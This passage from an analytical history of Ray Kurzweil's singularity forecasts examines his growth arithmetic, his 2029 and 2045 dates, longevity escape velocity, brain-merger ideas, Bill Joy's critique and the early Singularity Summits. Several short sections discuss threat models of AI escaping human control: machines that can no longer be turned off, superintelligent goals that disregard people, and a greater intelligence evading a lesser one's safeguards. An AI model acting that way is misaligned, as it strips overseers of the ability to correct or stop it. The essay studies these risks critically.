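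This overstates the result, since the rate reaches each of those values only at the end of the decade. The integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100 is about 14,760 years. Kurzweil's claim that the next century's worth of progress would take only 25 years fits the same shortcut, because 20 + 40 + half of 80 is 100. On a smooth curve it takes 30 years. An error of this size hardly matters to his case. The doubling itself is a bigger problem, because he based it on his own judgment of how long major changes take, and other people could choose different changes.

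The historian Michael Bess thought the arithmetic led to absurdity. In *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, he started from Kurzweil's claim that all the achievements of the twentieth century would take only 20 years at the rate of progress in 2000. The world would achieve as much again in 14 years, and then again in 7. Bess continued the halving for fifteen rounds and found that after about 27 years, a twentieth century's worth of change would take place every eight hours.

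Kurzweil's assumption does not lead to that conclusion. If the rate doubles every decade, successive portions of this size take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The intervals get shorter, but they do not keep halving, and the eight-hour century is about 144 years away. Even if the acceleration itself speeds up, as Kurzweil believed, each interval need not be half the last. Bess had turned an exponential curve into one that reaches infinity, an easy mistake to make because the second interval given, 7 years, is half the first, 14.

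### How he reached 2029 and 2045

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Ten billion brains would perform 2 × 10^26. Using his fitted formula, he projected that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain in about 2023 and of ten billion in about 2049.

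Kurzweil argued that errors in these estimates matter little. If computing per dollar doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity moves the date by less than seven years. This is correct, but the dates depend heavily on the doubling time. The table starts from the formula's value for 2000, about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000, and varies only the growth rate after that.

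| Growth after 2000 | $1,000 buys one brain | $1,000 buys ten billion brains |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 2023–24 | 2049 |
| Doubling every year | 2023 | 2056 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 2034 | 2084 |
| Doubling every two years | 2046 | 2112 |

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil lowered his estimate of the brain's computing power to about 10^16 calculations per second. The German magazine Computerwoche printed his timeline, in which $1,000 buys that much computing power in 2020 and computers can simulate an entire brain in 2025. His date of 2029 for human-level AI depends on both hardware and software. He wrote that enough computing power is necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers would get the software by reverse engineering the brain.

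According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil reported that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. He concluded that by the end of the 2020s both hardware and software would be ready for a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. AI Impacts objects that he showed the software improving quickly in some sense, but never measured the improvement in years or compared it with the hardware. The 2029 date is therefore partly a guess, because he calculated only when the hardware would be ready.

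The calculation behind the 2045 date uses total spending on computing as well as its price. Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. He also expected the world to spend at least a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000. The computers built in one year would then perform 10^26 calculations per second, as many as all living human brains. He did not date the singularity to the early 2030s, because he thought human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10^26 calculations per second. A year's new computers would then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he set the date at 2045.

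AI Impacts finds no reason why a factor of a billion should count as a singularity and a factor of one should not. Machines' advantages in accuracy and endurance also don't show that they are better than people overall. Because Kurzweil expected computing to improve so fast, a threshold of a million instead of a billion would bring the date forward by only about five years. But that speed is questionable. To get from 10^17 in the early 2030s to 10^26 in the mid-2040s, computing per dollar has to double every five or six months. When Kurzweil wrote the book, he put the rate at about once a year, which would delay 10^26 until the early 2060s.

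Kurzweil has not changed his predicted date. He is even more confident of it in his 2024 sequel, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*.

### Whether the growth can last

Kurzweil expected critics to compare technology to rabbits in a new country, which multiply exponentially until they run out of food and space. In his 2005 book he called this "the criticism from Malthus" and replied that the two resources an evolutionary process uses, the order it has already built up and the variety of its surroundings, hardly run out. Matter and energy do limit computing, but he estimated that people would not come near those limits in this century.

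Bess compared the growth to a nuclear chain reaction, which doubles very fast until it has used up the uranium or blown it apart. Theodore Modis, a forecaster who works with growth curves, argued that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential and that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits better. Kurzweil spoke of a "knee" in the exponential curve, after which growth explodes. Modis calculated that if the curve is logistic, the quantity will grow only about 100-fold after the knee.

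Kurzweil's cascade answers the objection that any one technology must level off, but not Modis's objection if the cascade as a whole is a larger S-curve. The early part of a logistic curve is almost identical to an exponential, so a century of data from that part fits both equally well. An exponential curve also has no knee, because it has the same shape everywhere and the place where it appears to turn upwards depends on the scale of the graph.

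Critics also accused Kurzweil of picking milestones to suit his curve. In response, he plotted fifteen lists by different authors together in the 2005 book. This shows he did not invent the pattern, but all fifteen authors lived at about the same time and would share a bias towards recent events. People remember more of the recent past than of the distant past, so a list of great events drawn up in any century would probably show them becoming more frequent towards the present. This bias does not affect the data on computers.

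In October 2005 Tyler Emerson, director of the Singularity Institute, the movement's main organisation, defended Kurzweil in the comments on a review at Crooked Timber, an academic blog. The physicist Seth Lloyd had calculated that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 10^50 calculations per second. Emerson argued that because this limit was so far off and growth had been steady for a century through five technologies, critics needed extraordinary evidence that growth would slow. Another commenter, abb1, replied that many things go on for hundreds of years and then stop. Emerson had said in an earlier comment that trend data are much more useful qualitatively than quantitatively, especially for predicting when the singularity might come, so he was defending the direction of Kurzweil's trends without relying on his dates.

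### The complexity of the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known objection to the software half of the argument in 2011. They described a "complexity brake", in which the further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Understanding of the mind would therefore slow even if the instruments kept improving. The neuroscientist David Linden added that Kurzweil had confused collecting data with gaining insight. Genome sequencing became exponentially faster and cheaper, while knowledge of what genes do grew slowly.

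Kurzweil's standard reply to such objections was that the design of the brain has to fit into the genome. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition, including one sequence that occurs 300,000 times. Kurzweil estimated that compressing the repetition would leave about 23 million bytes, less than the size of Microsoft Word. The brain is far more complicated than its initial design, but he thought that most of the extra complexity comes from partly random wiring, which experience then prunes and strengthens. In his view, engineers would need to copy only the initial design and the method of learning.

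This is a strong argument against the idea that the brain is too complicated ever to understand, but it is much less useful for estimating how long the work will take. A short set of instructions can be very hard to interpret, and the genome works only inside a living cell that already contains the machinery to carry it out. Linden expected people to understand the brain fully one day, though much later than Kurzweil did.

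### What exponential intelligence would mean

Kurzweil wrote about intelligence, but he measured hardware. Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, asked what it would mean for intelligence to grow exponentially. The answer depends on the scale. If a machine scores 10, then 100, then 1,000, its growth is exponential, but the logarithms of those scores are 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line. Calculations per second have a natural scale, but intelligence has none that everybody accepts.

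Walsh also doubted that thinking faster makes a machine more capable, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He thought the idea of a singularity confuses being good at a task with being able to improve one's own ability to learn. Neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images by 2016, but this had not improved their learning algorithms, which people still refined by hand. Each advance might also be smaller than the last, or the problems might become harder more quickly than the machines improve. Some problems take so much computation that even exponential growth in speed would not be enough to solve them.

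Kurzweil had arguments for expecting more than speed. In the 2001 essay he pointed out that his team had spent years teaching one research computer to recognise continuous speech, and that anyone could then download what it had learned in seconds. A person who has learned French cannot pass it on this way. He concluded that a machine that reaches human level will necessarily go far beyond it, because the machine can also share its skills, remember accurately and work without tiring. This is a convincing argument that such machines would surpass people. Walsh largely agreed and expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he disputed that a runaway would follow. The ability to copy skills between machines does not show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

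Walsh's observation that learning systems do not help to improve their own design is now out of date, but the question of diminishing returns is still open. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises the debate as it stood in late 2026. The writer Ramez Naam argued that each gain in AI capability produces a smaller speed-up in research, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that progress at the AI company Anthropic had accelerated in late 2025. METR guessed, partly from data that are not public, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. These researchers are in effect trying to measure how much additional knowledge a given increase in computing power produces, which Kurzweil's model simply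 assumed.

### Demand for computing

All these objections are about whether computing can go on improving. The Australian economist John Quiggin asked what would happen to the economy if it did. His *Singularity draft review* (2005), signed John Q, is the review on which Emerson commented. Quiggin had published its main argument a week earlier in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), on Crooked Timber.

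Quiggin noticed that his copy of Kurzweil's book took about six weeks to arrive from America, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. Computers and communications had improved enormously in recent decades, but Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier. He accepted that computing power would probably grow a thousandfold in twenty years. Computers might then do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to economic growth would shrink towards zero. Or digital technology might take over one industry after another, and each would then start to improve at the speed of Moore's law. Technical progress in communications jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent when the industry went digital around 1990.

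Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, a measure of how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much computing and spend 41 per cent more on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29 per cent less. Computing therefore takes up a growing share of the economy and growth accelerates when the elasticity is above one, while the share shrinks when it is below one. Only an elasticity very close to one keeps the economy growing at its usual rate of about 3 per cent, which economists call a knife-edge result. Quiggin thought the actual figure was slightly above one. He was not convinced that the singularity was near, but he thought even a small chance of accelerating growth was worth planning for.

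Emerson's defence did not address this, since a low price does not guarantee that people want more of something. Kurzweil answered it in one of his essays, where he expected knowledge to make up nearly all the value of all products by 2030, because nanotechnology would let people make almost any object from cheap raw materials and a design file. Every industry would then be an information industry. Quiggin replied that after two decades nanotechnology had produced a great deal of hype and very little else.

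In 2015 the American economist William Nordhaus devised statistical tests of whether a singularity was approaching. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace ordinary labour and capital. If the replacement is easy enough, growth accelerates without limit as computing gets cheaper, and economic data should already show signs of this, such as a steadily rising share of income going to computing. He concluded from the tests that a singularity was not near. The tests used data from before the recent growth of AI, so they cannot rule out an acceleration that began later.

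Quiggin republished his review twice in late 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), dated 19 October, he remarked that Kurzweil's book had anticipated nearly all the claims people were now making about AI. In November, *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) applied the elasticity test to the companies building data centres. The price of using AI models was falling steeply and demand was rising fast, but the companies needed demand to rise fast enough to bring in the revenue they expected. Quiggin wrote that if AI transforms programming and mathematics but leaves most other work unchanged, society will still benefit greatly, but most of the money invested in the data centres will be lost. He found this outcome a little more plausible than AI taking over the economy, but said nobody could be sure.

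## Kurzweil's case that AI would extend human life, 1999 to 2024

Vinge had used the growth of computing to forecast the end of the human era. Kurzweil used it to forecast much longer lives. From *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) to *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he presented the singularity as an event that extends human life and ability. This benign-outcome framing depends on an argument that runs through Kurzweil's books and essays. It has five premises:

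1. Medicine is becoming an information technology, because biologists can read genes and are learning to rewrite them.
2. Information technologies improve exponentially, so medicine will too.
3. People who stay alive long enough will therefore reach longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year to their remaining life expectancy every year.
4. Robots the size of blood cells will repair the body from inside and join the brain to computers.
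5. Most of a person's thinking will then take place outside biological cells, in a form that engineers can copy and store.

Kurzweil concluded that advanced AI will be an extension of people and not a rival to them. The faster progress against disease that he expects would be welcome even if nobody ever copied a mind, but it would not by itself make AI part of people. His conclusion also requires brains and computers to merge.

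### Three bridges

In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), whose subtitle begins "Live Long Enough to Live Forever", Kurzweil and the physician Terry Grossman turned the argument into advice. They described three bridges to a very long life. The first is what people can already do with diet, exercise, supplements and medical tests, and it only has to keep them healthy until the second is ready. The second is biotechnology, which would let doctors switch off harmful genes and grow young tissue. The third is nanotechnology combined with AI, which would rebuild the body so that it need not wear out. They followed the book in 2009 with *Transcend*, a programme of nine steps.

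As an inventor, Kurzweil had tried to finish each product when the market was ready for it, and he applied the same thinking about timing to his own body. At 53, he wrote that his generation was "right on the edge" and had to look after its health the old-fashioned way for a while longer to avoid being the last to die prematurely.

In a Q&A about his 2005 book, Kurzweil gave dates for the later bridges. He predicted that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, when doctors would overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. Nanotechnology would mature in the 2020s, and human-level AI would arrive by the end of that decade. In the 2030s, human intelligence would become mostly non-biological.

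*The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's exponential trends and his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In the introduction, he again calls "singularity" a metaphor for a change too radical for people to comprehend with their present intelligence, but he adds that people will enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

His definition has shifted more than his dates. In the 2005 questions and answers he called the merger of people and technology "just the precursor" to the singularity, which would come when machines redesigned themselves so fast that unenhanced people could no longer follow. In a passage of the 2024 book quoted by the Human Life Review, he describes the merger itself as the singularity. He says nanotechnology will extend the brain with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving people millions of times the computing power they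 were born with. He had also used the word for the merger in some earlier essays, so in 2024 he was choosing between two of his own meanings. The 2024 definition includes a good outcome, because the singularity would not have happened if machines far surpassed people without merging with them.

### Medicine as an information technology

Kurzweil had good evidence that biologists were handling information faster. They took 14 years to sequence HIV and 31 days for the SARS virus. Halfway through the Human Genome Project, they had sequenced only 1 per cent of the genome. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Society*, Kurzweil recalled thinking that the work was almost done, because 1 per cent is only seven doublings from 100 per cent.

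Kurzweil also gave examples of what biologists might do with the information. With RNA interference, they can turn off a chosen gene by blocking the messages that carry its instructions. When researchers blocked a gene that tells fat cells to store calories, mice ate a lot, stayed thin and lived about 20 per cent longer. Kurzweil also expected doctors to make young heart cells from a patient's skin and send them through the bloodstream every day, so that after a year 99 per cent of the heart would be young.

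The genome project had a fixed target and an output that scientists could count, which is why the doublings predicted its end so well. Doctors, by contrast, have to find out whether a treatment works in a living body. To show that a drug slows human ageing, researchers must follow people while they age. Faster computers do not shorten that wait unless simulations become good enough to replace the trial.

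Fight Aging!, a site that advocates life extension, concedes in *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* that progress has been slow and that no therapy aimed at ageing itself is yet in widespread clinical use. The site argues that an industry trying to repair the causes of ageing should do better over decades than one that treats its symptoms. That is plausible, but it gives no reason to expect exponential improvement.

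### Escape velocity and the record of human lifespans

The bridge argument allows a cure for ageing to arrive in stages. In *Escape Velocity*, Aubrey de Grey (2004) discussed a radio debate between the biologist David Sinclair and the bioethicist Leon Kass. Sinclair thought worries about unlimited lives were unfounded because medicine could add only about 30 per cent to the human lifespan. Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to advances far beyond what anyone expected. De Grey campaigned for longer lives and Kass feared them, but de Grey thought Kass was right on this point. If a therapy adds 20 years to patients' lives, researchers have 20 more years to develop the next one for them.

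Kurzweil thought life expectancy was already rising at an accelerating rate. In the essay he wrote at 53, he estimated that it had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth, and more than a hundred days a year by his own time. He expected it to rise by more than a year every year "within ten years", or by about 2011, when he would have been 63. In 2024, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he told an audience at South by Southwest that diligent people would reach this point by 2029, when he will be 81. The first bridge therefore has to last him 18 years longer than he planned. He had also claimed in 2009 that by 2024 technology could restore him to a biological age of forty.

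In rich countries, an adult's risk of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age. To reach escape velocity, where people grow older without that risk rising, medicine must therefore halve the death rate at every age every eight years, a fall of about 8.3 per cent a year. A person of 90 would then face the same risk as at 60. People would still not be immortal, because at a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, half of any group would die within 69 years.

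In the countries with the best record, life expectancy at birth has risen by about three months a year since 1850, according to *Ethics of a long life*. If adults of all ages had shared equally in a gain of that size, their death rates would have fallen by about 2 per cent a year, a quarter of what escape velocity requires. However, much of the gain went to the young. Preventing the death of a baby adds perhaps 80 years to one life but doesn't extend the life of a man of 60, and doctors cannot repeat the gain once almost all babies survive.

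In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), Jay Olshansky, Willcox, Demetrius and colleagues examined whether the rise in life expectancy was still accelerating. They used national death records from Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). Gains had slowed since 1990. Only South Korea and Hong Kong had periods of very rapid increase, and these were temporary. The biologist William Mair pointed out in *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024) that average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 while the maximum lifespan did not change.

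*Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, in sportärztezeitung, reports that Olshansky and colleagues thought at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men were likely to reach 100. They made an exception for a future in which medicine slows biological ageing itself. Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues had predicted the slowdown in 1990. That forecast came true three decades later, which makes it better evidence than a curve drawn afterwards through the same data.

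Other demographers have reached similar results by following people born in the same year. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* reports that life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each successive year of birth from 1900 to 1938. It forecasts a pace 37 to 52 per cent slower for later generations, depending on the method. Even when the researchers doubled the expected future improvement in death rates, life expectancy rose by only 0.32 years with each year of birth from 1939 to 2000. The pace slows mainly because deaths at young ages have already become rare.

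However, in the 1960s many experts thought that death rates had little further to fall, because medicine had nearly eliminated infectious disease as a cause of death. Then doctors learned to prevent and treat heart disease. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* recounts this and adds that researchers proposed several upper limits to human life during the twentieth century, and people later passed all of them. Life expectancy is still rising in leading regions of Spain, Italy and Switzerland. A similar breakthrough against cancer or dementia could restart progress elsewhere.

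These arguments make it unwise to declare a permanent limit, but they don't justify Kurzweil's extrapolation. He expected his biotechnology revolution to peak in the 2010s. According to *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*, gains slowed after 2011 in every country studied except Norway, partly because progress against heart disease and cancer had slowed. Escape velocity now depends on a treatment for ageing that does not yet exist. One may be possible, but the trend in life expectancy gives no reason to expect it by 2029.

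### Nanorobots and brain implants

The third bridge consists of nanobots, robots small enough to travel through capillaries. Kurzweil expected them to destroy germs, correct errors in DNA and deliver nutrients, so that people would eat only for pleasure. His favourite was the "respirocyte", an artificial red blood cell designed by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas. People with a tenth of their red cells replaced by respirocytes could sit at the bottom of a pool for four hours without breathing.

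Billions of nanobots in the brain would also communicate with neurons. To create virtual reality, they would replace the signals from a person's eyes and ears. Later they would link the brain's hundred trillion connections to a million times as many artificial ones. Kurzweil wrote in about 2001 that animal experiments had already shown the basic feasibility of this.

The respirocyte was a design on paper, and no doctor was using robots of this kind by late 2026. The "microrobots" that engineers have tested in animals are mostly small particles or capsules steered with magnets from outside the body. They can carry a drug to a chosen place, but they have no onboard computer and do not exchange signals with neurons.

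Brain implants are further along. Kurzweil cited cochlear implants, which let deaf people hear, and implants for Parkinson's disease. He wrote that the Parkinson's implants replace the brain cells that the disease destroys, but they actually send electrical pulses into surviving tissue to change its activity. Doctors can influence a damaged circuit this way without reproducing what its cells did, which is much easier than moving part of a mind into a machine.

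Neuralink put its first implant into a patient in January 2024. The device has 1,024 electrodes and lets people with paralysis control a computer. Kurzweil wanted contact at billions of points, about a million times as many, which would take twenty doublings. At one doubling a year, that number would be reached in 2044, close to his date for the singularity, but at one every two years it would be reached in 2064. Engineers would also have to know what signals to send through the electrodes. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists Kurzweil as an adviser to Subsense, a company developing brain interfaces.

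### Would the copy be the same person?

Even a perfect interface would extend a person's life only if the person survived the merger. Kurzweil's answer is patternism, the view that a person is a continuing pattern of information rather than the matter that carries it. He compared himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past a rock, which remains even though the water changes every few milliseconds. The body also replaces its molecules, though more slowly than he claimed. An adult skeleton takes about ten years to renew itself, not one, but the speed doesn't affect the comparison.

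Kurzweil himself found a serious problem with this view. Suppose engineers scan him while he sleeps and build an exact copy. The copy has his memories and his pattern, but Kurzweil is still in bed, so the copy is not him. If the engineers then destroy the original, Kurzweil is dead, even if nobody else notices. Now suppose they replace his parts one by one instead. The result is still a new Kurzweil and no old one, so gradual replacement must kill him too. But nature already replaces his parts gradually. Is he constantly giving way to somebody who merely resembles him? Kurzweil called this "the ultimate ontological question" and left it open.

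The claim that gradual replacement is equivalent to copying a person and destroying the original is doubtful. Both have the same end result, but in gradual replacement each new part works alongside the old ones, and there is never a second person. Someone who thinks survival depends on this continuity can accept that Kurzweil would survive gradual replacement but would die if he were copied and the original destroyed. This view implies that a person is more than a pattern, because the pattern's history matters too.

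This solution also rules out back-ups as a way to survive. A back-up switched on after a death is a copy, and on Kurzweil's own reasoning a copy is somebody else. It might comfort the family and finish the dead person's work, but only a gradual merger could extend his life. Kurzweil did not always mention this difficulty in public. At a 2009 conference, a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) heard him argue that replacing the brain with mechanical parts is no big deal, since the brain replaces itself all the time. Kurzweil (2013) promised a back-up only for the digital part of a person's intelligence, though he found it frightening that people have none for the information in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

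The computer scientist David Gelernter rejected the comparison of minds with software. A program can move between computers, but, as he put it in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia*, Joe Schwartz's mind cannot run on Melissa Feinstein's brain. This is true of existing brains, because each person's memories consist partly of how their brain cells connect. But it does not rule out running Joe's mind on a machine that could imitate those connections.

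Susan Schneider, a philosopher who directs the Center for the Future of AI, Mind & Society, warns in a passage that Fortune reprinted that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it. Microchips might not support consciousness, in which case the enhanced person would behave normally but feel nothing. Even if the chips worked, she writes, "After too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you."

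Patternism doesn't answer the second worry, because if a person is a pattern, a sufficiently different pattern is a different person. Kurzweil would reply that the pattern changes slowly, and he has some support from ordinary life. A woman of 50 differs enormously from the baby she once was, and hardly anybody thinks the baby died. But Kurzweil proposed multiplying the brain's connections by a million within a few decades, which has no parallel in ordinary life. Schneider claims only that there is a risk, and she has shown that.

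In the same article, Kurzweil describes AI as a way of "expanding who we are" and says that expansion defines being human. But even if the enhanced being is human, it may not be the same person who agreed to the enhancement. *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, an online reply to one of Kurzweil's critics, has the same gap. It argues that an atom-for-atom copy of a person would be as human as a baby conceived by IVF. That is probably right, but it doesn't establish whether the original person would wake up.

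Kurzweil accepted that no scientific test can detect consciousness. He predicted that machines would behave so convincingly that people would come to believe the machines had feelings, and he called this a prediction about psychology and politics. People may therefore have to decide whether to merge with machines without knowing whether anyone conscious will remain afterwards.

### Bill Joy and the Stanford symposium

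In autumn 1998, Bill Joy was sitting in a hotel bar with Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle, who were arguing about conscious robots. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Its promise of near-immortality alarmed Joy, who felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome.

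*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) appeared in the magazine Wired in April 2000. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might need only knowledge. Unlike a bomb, an engineered germ or a runaway nanobot could also copy itself. Joy feared that a few individuals, or even a laboratory accident, could cause destruction on a scale that once only states could.

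Joy also described a danger that could arise without malice or accident. Kurzweil had quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In it, people let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for anyone to turn them off. Kaczynski had badly injured Joy's friend Gelernter, but Joy thought the reasoning had some merit. He asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about Kurzweil's vision of merging with robots, and Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

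Kurzweil wrote that intelligent machines would result from thousands of small steps, each a sensible next product for some company. Joy agreed that the advances would be small and sensible, but he thought they would add up to great danger. Gradual development makes Kurzweil's forecast more believable, but it does not make the result any safer, because nobody ever has to decide whether to accept that result.

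Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as proof that countries can do this. He admitted that the new technologies would be harder to give up, because companies wanted them for peaceful products, and that inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale. He rejected defensive shields because he thought an artificial immune system strong enough to stop nanobots might attack the living world it was meant to protect.

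On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a free public symposium at Stanford University. Zero Powers (2000) had posted the announcement, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, to a mailing list a few days earlier. The main speakers were Kurzweil, Joy, the roboticist Hans Moravec and John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms. Foresight Institute's *Controversial spiritual robots debate now online* called it the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years. The debate was somewhat one-sided, because Hofstadter had invited nobody who believed that intelligence requires a biological brain, as Mike Linksvayer (2000) pointed out in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*. The speakers could therefore argue about whether intelligent robots would be good for people without first showing that anyone could build them.

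Moravec answered Joy in a talk transcribed in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*. He compared society to a body that develops an immune system after germs appear. He said that if somebody released an engineered disease, it might do considerable damage, but a thousand times as many people would then work to fight it as had created it. He put the chance of stopping the technologies at "essentially zero", because any company that made its processes slightly better would grow at the expense of the others. He added that people who moved their minds into machines could no longer catch a disease.

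An immune system learns from infections that the body survives. Moravec's comparison therefore works for dangers that leave most people alive to respond, such as a new epidemic, but not for one that kills everybody the first time.

### Kurzweil's answer to Joy

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*. He acknowledged the dangers and claimed some credit for bringing them to Joy's attention, but the two disagreed about how much technology to give up. Kurzweil argued that a ban on a whole field such as nanotechnology would fail, because nanotechnology just continues a trend in which engineers everywhere make things smaller. He said a ban would also drive the work underground, where terrorists would have a monopoly on the expertise, and would deny treatment to millions of people with cancer.

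Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means banning particular designs. Under a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, engineers would promise not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another rule would forbid machines to carry their own replication instructions. They would have to request them each time from a secure central computer, whose operators could refuse. He also wanted regulators, police surveillance and research on defences. By 2005 he had proposed to Congress a project to respond quickly to new viruses, on the scale of the wartime atomic bomb programme.

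His test case was the computer virus, which also copies itself. People once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defensive software improved along with them. Kurzweil estimated that the damage from viruses was less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers. He answered the objection that computer viruses do not kill people by saying that society would work much harder to stop a threat that did.

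Kurzweil's position is stronger than Joy's for biology and nanotechnology. Kurzweil could name rules that researchers might obey without giving up their field, while Joy had no plan for getting competing companies to abandon profitable work. The comparison with computer viruses is less convincing, because programmers built their defences by learning from many attacks that each did limited harm.

Kurzweil argued for a benign outcome but never promised safety. Joy quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and adding that people had always accused him of optimism. Taken literally, these odds allow for an almost 50% chance of disaster.

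### Whose goals would the machines have?

Early in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil repeats Joy's question of who can guarantee that robots more intelligent than people will stay friendly, but he never answers it. The essay's special rules deal with germs and nanobots, and a central computer that withholds the instructions for replication would be little use against a machine clever enough to obtain them.

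In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that non-biological intelligence would be embedded in society and would therefore reflect its values, so the best precaution was to promote liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge now. He admitted that this was vague, but he thought no purely technical method could succeed, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around a lesser one's measures. A magazine profile, *I Robot*, reports an even more hopeful version, in which superhuman computers will love and honour people as their ancestors.

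Yudkowsky's argument for Friendly AI is also an objection to this. Exponential growth increases how much computing a machine can do, but it does not make the machine's goals good. Two machines with the same computing power may have opposite aims. If a machine's goals take no account of people, more computing power only makes it more dangerous.

Kurzweil's best reply is that this objection assumes a machine separate from people. If AI develops inside human brains and in products that millions of people use and correct, there may never be an independent superintelligence whose goals have to be made compatible with ours, because AI's goals would be human goals from the start. This is a real alternative to Yudkowsky's picture of a single program that rewrites itself in a laboratory. It also explains why Kurzweil worried more about what people might do with technology than about what it might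 do by itself.

Kurzweil's own timetable weakens this reply, however. He expected human-level AI by 2029 but did not expect the non-biological part of human intelligence to predominate until the 2030s. He also wrote that machines would be able to redesign themselves faster and faster. So for some years capable, self-improving machines would exist without yet being part of any person, and if their goals were bad, a merger in the 2030s would come too late.

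Merging with AI also leaves open whose goals would prevail. Kurzweil assumed that a person's biological intelligence stays fixed while the artificial part doubles every year. After twenty years the artificial part would be about a million times larger than at the start. If it had aims of its own, the original brain would be about as poorly placed to control it as Vinge's slow-witted jailers were to control their prisoner. If it served the person faithfully, the outcome would depend on what that person wanted. Joy noted Moravec's warning about how dangerous a human could be after becoming an unbounded superintelligent robot.

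People also disagree about what "society's values" are. Kurzweil conceded in *Promise and Peril* that there often seems to be no consensus on what human values should be. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the same problem in a 2026 interview excerpted by Fortune, asking "aligned to whose values?"

Kurzweil expected some people to refuse enhancement. In one of the essays he reposted in 2020, he wrote that the machines would appear to these people as "transcendent servants", meeting all their material and emotional needs with only a tiny fraction of the machines' thinking. These people would not be part of the AI, so the claim that it is an extension of its users does not show that they would be safe. They would depend entirely on the AI's goodwill, and Kurzweil gave no reason why that goodwill should last.

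## The Singularity Summits, 2006 to 2012

Kurzweil expected a good outcome to follow from ordinary progress and human values, while the Singularity Institute thought somebody would have to engineer it. For seven years they shared a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which became the institute's main public event. In December 2012 the institute sold the conference along with its own name.

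### Stanford, May 2006

The first Summit took place on 13 May 2006 at Stanford University, where Hofstadter had held his symposium on spiritual robots six years earlier. Admission was free and the hall had room for about 1,800 people, according to the online event listing *singularity summit at stanford* (michaelroyames, 2006). Two days before the Summit, the novelist Cory Doctorow, one of the speakers, wrote in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006) that the event was full and had a waiting list.

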